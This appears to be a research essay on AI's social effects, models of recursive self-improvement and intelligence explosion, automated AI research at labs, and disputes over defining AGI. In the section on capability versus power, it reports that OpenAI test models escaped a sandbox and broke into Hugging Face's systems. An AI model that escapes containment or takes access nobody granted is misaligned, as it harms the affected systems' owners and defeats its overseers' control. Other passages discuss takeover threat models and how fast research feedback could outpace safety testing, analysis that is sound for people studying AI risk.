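In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues looked for effects outside the laboratory. They collected almost 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress. "Death tax", for example, is a more Republican phrase than "estate tax".

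Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had made liberal authors more liberal and conservative authors more conservative. The shifts were about 0.003 on the study's scale, but comments cluster so tightly that a shift that size would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Replies that looked machine-written tended to take the side of the post they answered, which would fit with sycophancy. Hostility fell over the same period.

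Their regression results also give the change within each year:

| Change in average score after 30 November | Year before ChatGPT's release | Year of ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 |
| Conservative authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 |

In the year of ChatGPT's release, neither group moved noticeably towards its own extreme. The estimated polarization comes almost entirely from the comparison with the previous year, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and his co-authors treat that movement as the normal seasonal pattern and conclude that ChatGPT prevented it from recurring.

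The way Wang and colleagues sorted authors could also explain the result. They classed authors as liberal or conservative using comments from June to the start of December 2021. Someone who happened to use a lot of liberal phrases that autumn would go into the liberal group and then probably look more moderate in the winter, even if their views hadn't changed. No similar shift would appear in 2022, a year after the sorting. The distortion would be greatest for people who post rarely, because a few comments determine their group, and the estimated effect was about four times as large among infrequent authors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to infrequent authors using ChatGPT more, which they infer from the style of the comments.

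They also tried false launch dates and found no earlier polarization, which supports their result. A more convincing test would sort authors by comments written before both periods. The fall in hostility does appear in the year of ChatGPT's release, but the midterm elections were held three weeks before the launch, so tempers may have cooled because the elections were over.

Even if the polarization on r/politics was real, the evidence covers only three months on one forum with the earliest version of ChatGPT. A similar study of a whole country would be hard, because ChatGPT became available to most Americans at the same moment, which left no similar group without it. Elections, wars and changes to social media since then could also have affected division. Researchers could learn more by paying a randomly chosen group of regular users to stop for a few months, then comparing their hostility,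 trust and loneliness with those of users who continued.

### Division over AI itself

People can also become divided about AI, whether or not they use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. This increase doesn't by itself show greater division, because concern can rise without people disagreeing more about AI.

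For a while, Democrats and Republicans seemed about equally worried about AI. In 2023, three in four members of each party thought it could eventually threaten human existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), though the poll came from a think tank that favours caution. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in its surveys from 2021, but that the two were level by June 2025.

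In more recent polls, Democrats are more negative about AI. The table combines Pew's results with those of an AP-NORC survey, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figure for trust in regulation comes from another Pew survey, reported by The Next Web.

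| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in the US to regulate AI | Pew, March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 63% | 47% |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 68% | 55% |
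| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 66% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 40% | 24% |

The questions differ, so the table isn't enough to show that a party split opened up in 2026. But in Fox News' survey from early that year, Republicans were more likely than voters overall to be extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans (58% versus 52%). Republicans may have become less worried since then, as President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing its development. Or "take control" and "extinction" may worry different people. Asking one of these questions again in the same words would help to settle this.

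Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal about AI. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans held both views. Few people thought either party was better than the other at handling AI.

Younger Americans use AI more than older Americans but like it less. In a December 2025 poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use AI monthly, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But in the ABC survey, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This suggests that people don't fear AI only because it is unfamiliar. Young people may have more to lose, since they are the ones looking for entry-level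 jobs.

Richer and better-educated Americans tend to be more positive about AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that in April 2026, 54% of voters from households earning at least $100,000 viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters. An earlier survey, in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, found graduates at least 10 points more likely than non-graduates to call AI good for society, their daily lives and their jobs. But in the December poll, 49% of voters earning at least $50,000 thought AI would widen income gaps, compared with 37% of those earning less.

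Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Trust in government could be part of the reason. In a KPMG study that Axios reported in 2023, 49% of Americans had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 45% of people in Britain, 70% in India and 86% in China. By June 2026, 67% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same of American companies developing it responsibly.

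## How gradual progress could produce a sudden change

So far, measurements of AI's effects on jobs, elections and social division show no sharp break. That is weak evidence about the future, because steady growth in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another. AI could therefore bring on a new stage without a sudden leap in ability.

### Every line has a crossing date

Suppose x(t) is the capability of the best AI system at time t, and y is a line on the same scale that somebody calls AGI. The crossing date is the first time at which capability reaches the line:

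T(y) = the earliest t for which x(t) ≥ y

If AI capability rises smoothly from below the threshold to above it, there must be a date when it crosses. The same is true of a slightly higher or lower threshold. A child who grows steadily has a first day at 140 centimetres and a first day at 141, and nothing special happens on either. So historians might one day agree on the date when AI reached AGI, even if that week's systems were barely better than the previous week's.

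*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) starts from a curve of this kind, in which capability rises from 0 today towards 1, the most that the current approach to AI can achieve. AGI is at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Each advance makes the next one harder, so capability follows x(t) = rt/(1 + rt), where r is the basic pace of research. The curve reaches AGI after 1/r years and superintelligence after 4/r. Burtsev sets r at 1/24, which puts AGI in 2050, roughly in line with recent expert surveys, and superintelligence in 2122.

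Progress on this curve slows throughout. Capability is 0.489 one year before it crosses the AGI line and 0.510 one year after. If it had jumped from 0.4 to 0.6 overnight, it would have crossed every line between those values on the same date. Finding a jump therefore requires checking how close together the crossing dates for neighbouring lines are, because a single date can't show it.

### Just above and just below one

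Epidemics show how a small change can have a large effect. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* points out that a virus dies out if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, but can spread through a population if each infects 1.1. Starting from 100 cases, the first virus causes about 12 new cases in the twentieth round of infection, and the second causes about 670. A mutation that made the first virus slightly easier to catch would turn it into the second.

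AI research could behave in the same way if each improvement in AI helped to produce the next. If each improvement is on average 0.9 times the size of the one before, the improvements eventually die away, but if the average is 1.1, they keep growing. The average could rise from 0.9 to 1.1 over several years with no single dramatic advance.

Crossing the threshold would be hard to notice at the time. With reproduction numbers of 0.99 and 1.01, the two viruses would cause about 82 and 122 cases in the twentieth round, and a doctor with patchy records might not be able to tell them apart. Epidemics slow down as fewer people are left to infect, and AI research may similarly slow down as easy improvements run out.

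Second Thoughts bases its threshold on adaptability, suggesting that within decades AI might learn new jobs faster than displaced workers can retrain. One reader objected that AI doesn't seem to improve by adapting. An older model had turned a set of handwritten documents into gibberish, and the solution was to wait for a newer model that could read them. If that is typical, whether AI outpaces workers depends less on how well a system adapts than on how often companies release better ones.

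### The last few tasks

Bottlenecks can also turn gradual progress into a sudden change. If AI does a share f of some work at no cost in time, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job speeds up by 1/(1 − f). For a project that used to take 100 days, this gives:

| Share done by AI | Days of human work left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
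| 98% | 2 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

When human work limits a project's speed, automating the first half of the work doubles that speed, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work every year, the project would be twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, human work would no longer limit it. The ceiling on wages in Korinek and Suh's model changes just as sharply when the last task is automated.

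People more often use this arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to argue that change will be slow. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in hardware design, gives the version in which AI takes some time over its share. The speed-up is then 1/((1 − f) + f/s), where s is how many times faster AI works than people. If AI drafts designs 20 times faster and drafting was 20% of the project, the project goes only 1.235 times as fast. Even an instant draft would raise that only to 1.25. With 99% automation, the same AI would make the project about 17 times as fast, a long way short of 100. (The calculation assumes that each step waits for the one before, and real projects are less orderly.)

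A forum discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, applied this to AI research. One participant imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, with AI giving little help on ten of them. Those ten would make up at least 1% of the work, so progress could speed up by a factor of 100 at most. Another replied that an AI no better than a person at the ten activities could still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000. The first participant answered that speed is no use if the AI is bad at the task. If a very fast system chose poor experiments, for example, people would still have to choose them. Both points seem right, and the disagreement is about how long such weak spots will last.

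According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth from automated research slows if the tasks that only people can do disappear too slowly, or if AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient. In the second case, a laboratory with a fixed supply of computing power can run better automated researchers but no more of them.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

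Burtsev puts the feedback and the growing difficulty of research into one number:

R = χa/σ

The strength of the feedback, a, is how much a gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The second term, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and the training of the next system. The last term, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. Suppose an advance of 0.01 on Burtsev's scale could make research 6% more productive, half of that benefit remains, and the next advance is 2% harder. R is then 1.5, so the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, they fade.

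The basic pace of research, r, doesn't appear in the formula for R. A company that spent twice as much might reach every line sooner without being any closer to self-amplifying progress. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether R is above or below 1.

In the main simulations, χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI improves, while research gets steadily harder. Burtsev varies only the strength of the feedback. The table adds the starting value of R, which follows from his formula.

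| Feedback (a) | R at the start | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Between the first row and the last, AGI arrives about five times sooner, but the interval after it shrinks by a factor of 160. Feedback compounds, so it affects the later date more. Two forecasters who disagree modestly about when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree enormously about how much time people would have afterwards.

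Nothing special happens at the AGI line in any of these simulations. When a is 3, R rises above 1 at a capability of about 0.11 and drops below 1 again at about 0.30, well before AGI. When a is 6 or 15, R is above 1 from the first day. Burtsev also concludes that the boundary depends on how the whole development process works, and that AI need not reach any particular level of intelligence to cross it.

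Self-amplifying progress can also start slowly. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. With that delay, if R were 1.1, the improvement's effect would take at least 3.6 years to double, however much a company spent.

R can be above 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and, through published research or staff who change jobs, 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but across the two, each improvement leads to 1.1 more. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of this type took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while a group of closed laboratories that put in more effort took 6.1.

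Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour, so none of these dates is a forecast. The 72-year interval in the first row also depends on where he set the thresholds. Moving the superintelligence threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the interval to 32 years without any change in how AI develops. A shortage of computing power could delay reaching both thresholds, as it does in one of his other scenarios.

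### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to use data to estimate how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers, the supply of computing power or any other outside input. Contrary to Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, fully automated research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

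This calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that 10% more effort eventually brings 10% more efficiency, which adds about 0.6 points to the index. It still needs an estimate of how much each extra point raises research productivity. That figure has to be at least about 15% for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

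Their rough estimate is that each additional point in a model's score makes engineers 9% more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A gain of 9% a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. In terms of the virus example, each improvement leads to a little more than half of another. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

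The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and Cunningham and his co-authors think each point has been adding more lately. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 15% threshold could also be too low. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. It could also mean that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithms aren't improving faster as well, each unit of effort is producing less improvement, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

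Estimates differ on how quickly research gets harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites more favourable estimates for three areas of AI research, where each doubling of effort has produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. Once AI did all the research, any number above 1 would make progress accelerate. At 1.2 to 1.9, the pace would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. In several other fields, the typical estimate was above 1, but the difference was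 not statistically significant.

An acceleration could also be real but short. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks with answers it can check quickly, such as mathematics and software. Research laboratories might then change radically while hospitals and building sites carried on much as before.

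Politics could also interrupt the process. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Figures from inside the laboratories

Much of the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

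The 80% is a share of lines of code, but the bottleneck formula requires a share of time, so putting 80% into it does not show that research has become five times as fast. Engineers also spend time deciding what to build and checking what Claude has written. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck.

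The fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude has improved fastest at work with a fixed goal. In one test, it rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The comparison with the human researcher is more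 informative, at least for this kind of task.

Choosing what to do next is harder. AI can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but it is still much worse than a researcher who chooses well. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

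Anthropic doubts that this gap will prevent acceleration. It thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. People could then set directions for far more projects than before. This is plausible, but the formula still applies, so setting directions takes up a larger share of the remaining time as the other work gets faster.

The pace of AI progress as a whole is a more direct measure, and in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with an eightfold increase in code if at least half of the time still goes on work that AI hasn't made faster. It doesn't settle whether R is below 1, because a loop that had only just become self-sustaining would take years to double the pace.

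Shah and his co-authors quote I. J. Good's 1959 guess that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the transition would be very short, with little warning. But AI has become useful to its developers while the feedback still appears too weak to sustain itself, so researchers have a chance to watch it strengthen.

### Smooth in effort, sudden in time

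Measurements of capability show rapid growth with no obvious jump. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a person would need. Anthropic's article gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The article puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

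Steady doubling has no natural threshold. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every four months, it would go from one hour to eight hours in a year, and to 40 hours about nine months later. A manager who hands out work a day at a time might still feel that AI had become useful all at once. METR also found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the top of what its tests can measure, so a jump beyond that point would be difficult to see.

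Over many orders of magnitude of training compute, the Epoch index has risen by a nearly constant amount, about 15 points, for each tenfold increase. This trend relates capability to computing power, but it leaves open how quickly computing power will grow.

Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach to safety, which assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't leap ahead unless computing power, data or research effort does. They argue that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because thousands of researchers are solving separate problems and one breakthrough leaves the others unsolved. They also cite a study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train that model.

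Individual skills are less predictable, but Shah and his co-authors found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. These cases involved an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more, so tests on models of intermediate size might have shown more gradual improvement.

The choice of measure can also make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time. At 90% a step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Measuring single steps would show steady progress, but a customer who needs the whole task done would see a useless system become a reliable one. Shah and colleagues accept that people often care most about success on the whole task,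 and that it may be impossible to predict this from success on single steps.

The argument for future jumps that Shah and his co-authors find most convincing is that many new abilities might appear together once a system can reason coherently for long enough. They answer with the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This beats ordinary prompting only in models above a certain size, but its average results improve smoothly as models grow. Since other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely jump, they expect the effect to be minimal, though they allow that a completely new approach to AI could break the pattern.

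Assuming that capability rises steadily with research does not limit how fast AI could improve from one month to the next. Suppose capability rises by one point for every million hours of research. A company whose staff work a million hours a year would improve its AI by one point a year. If AI agents supplied a million equally good hours every week, the AI would improve by 52 points a year, and a graph of capability against research hours would still be a straight line.

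People who plan by the calendar could therefore face a sudden change even if Shah and colleagues are right. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AGI and superintelligence are less than six months apart, so a company that tested its systems every three months would test them only once or twice in between. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will also have to take over more of the safety work, so that checking can speed up along with research.

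## Whether there is a single intelligence threshold

Nobody has found a level of general intelligence at which AI's effects change abruptly. Researchers and companies have proposed many definitions of AGI, and today's systems meet some and fall well short of others. Critics conclude that AGI is a poor boundary between stages. They are right about any account that depends on the day AGI arrives, but many phased accounts do not need a specific arrival date.

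### The case that AGI is not a milestone

In 2025, after several commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil that AGI differs from the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could mistake the explosion for anything else, and the weapon affected the war almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to recognize and slow to have an effect.

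One objection to the threshold assumption is that no level of capability marks a sudden change in what AI systems are like. Language models play chess badly on their own, but a far more reliable o3 that always found the right web page and could run any program it downloaded would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine. It might well satisfy several definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience unless its developer retrained it, and it would probably fail at many real tasks.

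Each kind of definition of AGI has its own problem. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a standard nobody can check in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require AI to understand and reason as people do, which is difficult to observe. Definitions based on test scores are easier to apply, but developers can raise the scores without making a system more useful.

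Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a system everyone agreed to call AGI would take decades to transform the economy. Companies would have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganize, while workers moved to tasks that machines hadn't taken over. For the same reason, they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a gap that matters little if the benefits take decades to spread.

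On safety, they separate capability, which is how well a system solves problems, from power, which is what it can change in the world. A model may write excellent software, but people decide whether it can also order materials or give instructions to staff. They therefore reject the idea that people can no longer stay in control once capability passes a critical level.

If these premises hold, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody else a reason to act. A hospital would still need to check whether the system reads scans accurately, and a regulator would still need to know where people were using it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to experiment carefully before adopting AI, and governments to help useful applications spread.

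The premise that AI's effects will be slow fits the employment figures so far, although software can spread much faster than electric motors did. The claim that capability is separate from power is harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A system good enough at hacking can gain access that nobody chose to give it. This doesn't make AGI a milestone, however, because a system could be good at hacking and poor at much else.

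Narayanan and Kapoor also say they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. They think it might cause some abrupt effects even if AI spread slowly, and they want early warning systems for it. They point out that a system could count as AGI and be nowhere near improving itself, or the reverse.

### Naming the event that matters

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should drop the term "AGI". In the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as detecting credit card fraud, and "AGI" was a handy name for something much more capable. People meant slightly different things by it, but all of them were so far off that the differences hardly mattered. Toner compares the concept to a cloud that looks compact from a distance. AI has now reached the range of capabilities the term covers, so one person can reasonably think AGI has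 arrived while another thinks it is a decade away.

When people use AGI to predict a change of phase, Toner wants them to name the event they expect to cause the change and explain why. She offers four examples.

| Event | What could follow |
|---|---|
| AI does all AI research and development | An intelligence explosion |
| AI becomes as adaptable as people | Massive job losses that workers can't recover from |
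| AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could get rid of people |
| AI becomes conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People should treat it very differently |

These events could happen in any order. AI might do all of its own research while still relying on people to run the power stations. A single forecast of AGI would also hide the fact that a labour ministry and an AI safety laboratory would need to watch for different things.

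Toner's events are not all sharply defined. It would be hard to say when AI had become as adaptable as people, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. But each example links a cause to an effect, so people can argue about whether the link holds. She still finds the term "superintelligence" useful because it describes something further beyond today's systems. One reader replied that the term's meaning had already started to drift in the same way.

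### Two uneven systems

Toner thinks the definitions no longer describe the same point in AI's progress because AI is so jagged. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all of them at about the same time. To see the effect of uneven progress, suppose testers score two systems in four areas, with 100 as the level of a typical professional.

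| Area | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 160 | 110 |
| Programming | 140 | 100 |
| Running a long project | 60 | 90 |
| Learning on the job | 40 | 100 |

To say which system is more intelligent overall, the testers have to decide how much each area counts.

| Weights | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% each for mathematics and programming, 10% each for the rest | 130 | 103 |
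| 25% each | 100 | 100 |
| 10% each for mathematics and programming, 40% each for the rest | 70 | 97 |

A software company might choose the first set of weights and conclude that A is well ahead, while a building firm might choose the last and prefer B. With equal weights, the systems tie at exactly the professional level, although A would be very bad at running a building site. More testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because everyone already accepts the scores.

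The weights also change the date of AGI. Suppose A gains 20 points a year in every area, and AGI means a total of 100. With the software company's weights, A reached AGI a year and a half ago. With equal weights, it reaches AGI today, and with the building firm's weights, it will take another year and a half. If AGI instead means scoring 100 in every area, A is three years away. The four dates span four and a half years, even though A improves at a steady rate.

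If a new version of A scored higher in all four areas, it would rank above the old one however the areas were weighted. It is therefore much easier to tell that AI is improving than to say when it has improved enough to cross a threshold.

### Where different definitions draw the line

A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed several thresholds. Their levels of AGI depend on how well a system performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can handle. "Competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult, "expert" AGI the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" AGI the 99th. The scheme treats autonomy separately, so a very able system could still act only under close supervision. If a wide range meant most areas in the example, B would already be competent AGI because it has three of the four, while A would fall short with two.

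Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of artificial general intelligence on a leading theory of human cognition. They divided intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and compared AI with a well-educated adult. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory.

Each of the ten domains contributes at most a tenth of the total, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. If the testers in the example capped every score at 100, A's average would fall to 75 and B's to 97.5. But a system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory would still score 90%, even though that gap might make it a very poor employee.

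The strictest definitions set a minimum for individual tasks rather than for an average across them. Top human-expert-dominating AI, a term used in some forecasting models, must at least match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Neither A nor B comes close, since even a typical professional beats each of them at something.

Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. An official who heard that AGI was two years away would need to know which definition the forecaster was using.

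### What test scores have in common

The example assumes that A and B have very different strengths. If real systems that did well on one test usually did well on the rest, the choice of weights would matter less. Psychologists have found this pattern in people and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in AI.

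Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 tests, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He then calculated the single combination of the five scores that captured the most variation between models. This factor, G, accounted for 90% of that variation, compared with the 40% to 60% typical for people.

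Some of this only reflects progress, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, G still explained 77%. It explained 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. He thinks G weakened because companies had begun to specialize. But each period had only seven models, so a couple of unusual releases could account for much of the fall. On a set of four tests, the share dropped to 64% after September 2024, but that figure comes from just four models. His statistical checks didn't confirm a second general factor in any period where he could run them.

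Krakauer also sees signs that models trade one skill for another. After he removed G, seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated. Much of this negative correlation follows from the method. Removing a model's overall level leaves only how far it lies above or below that level on each test, and those differences have to roughly cancel out. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation would be around −0.25 even without trade-offs, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

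There seems to be a strong common factor, g, so anyone comparing models on tests like these can often ignore how the tests are weighted. But all five tests consist of short problems with answers that are easy to check, and they provide little evidence of whether a model can run a project for a month. There is also no natural dividing line in g. It rises from one release to the next, and language models already had general intelligence in the psychologists' sense in 2023.

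### Whether progress has a scale

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, doubts that anyone can measure progress towards AGI. He borrows a distinction from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as winning at chess, has a definite goal, a set of allowed moves and a way to recognize a solution. An ill-structured problem, such as dealing with climate change, lacks some of these. People first have to decide whether to cut emissions, capture carbon or build flood barriers, and may never be certain they chose well.

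Roitblat argues that people structure problems for AI by choosing its training data, goals and measures of success. A generally intelligent system would have to do this itself. He considers creating such a system an ill-structured problem too, because nobody knows what steps are needed or how to tell how many remain.

He adds that a correct answer doesn't reveal how a system found it. For example, a solver might be asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement and eventually conclude that they can't. A person might notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour. Both methods give the same answer, but the person's also works on larger boards, where trying every arrangement could take far too long.

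Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Roitblat allows for a jump in capability. Progress might stall until somebody makes the missing discoveries, and then AGI might be only a small step away. In that case there would be a real capability boundary after all, but nobody could foresee it.

Recent results count against some of Roitblat's claims about current models. He thought they wouldn't solve problems that require insight and have no known answer. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely, so Roitblat could reply that people had structured it.

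His point about method matters most when someone uses a test to predict how AI will handle unfamiliar work. An employer who can check the work itself, such as an accountant who receives correct tax returns every week, has little reason to ask whether general intelligence produced it.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the company's new model met the definition. The model had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the aim, and then plan a way to win.

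ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, published two results on launch day for the same model in different harnesses, the software around the model. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these and other results for several levels of reasoning effort.

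| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing how Astra kept track of its work made far more difference than letting it reason longer. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July by changing two similar settings.

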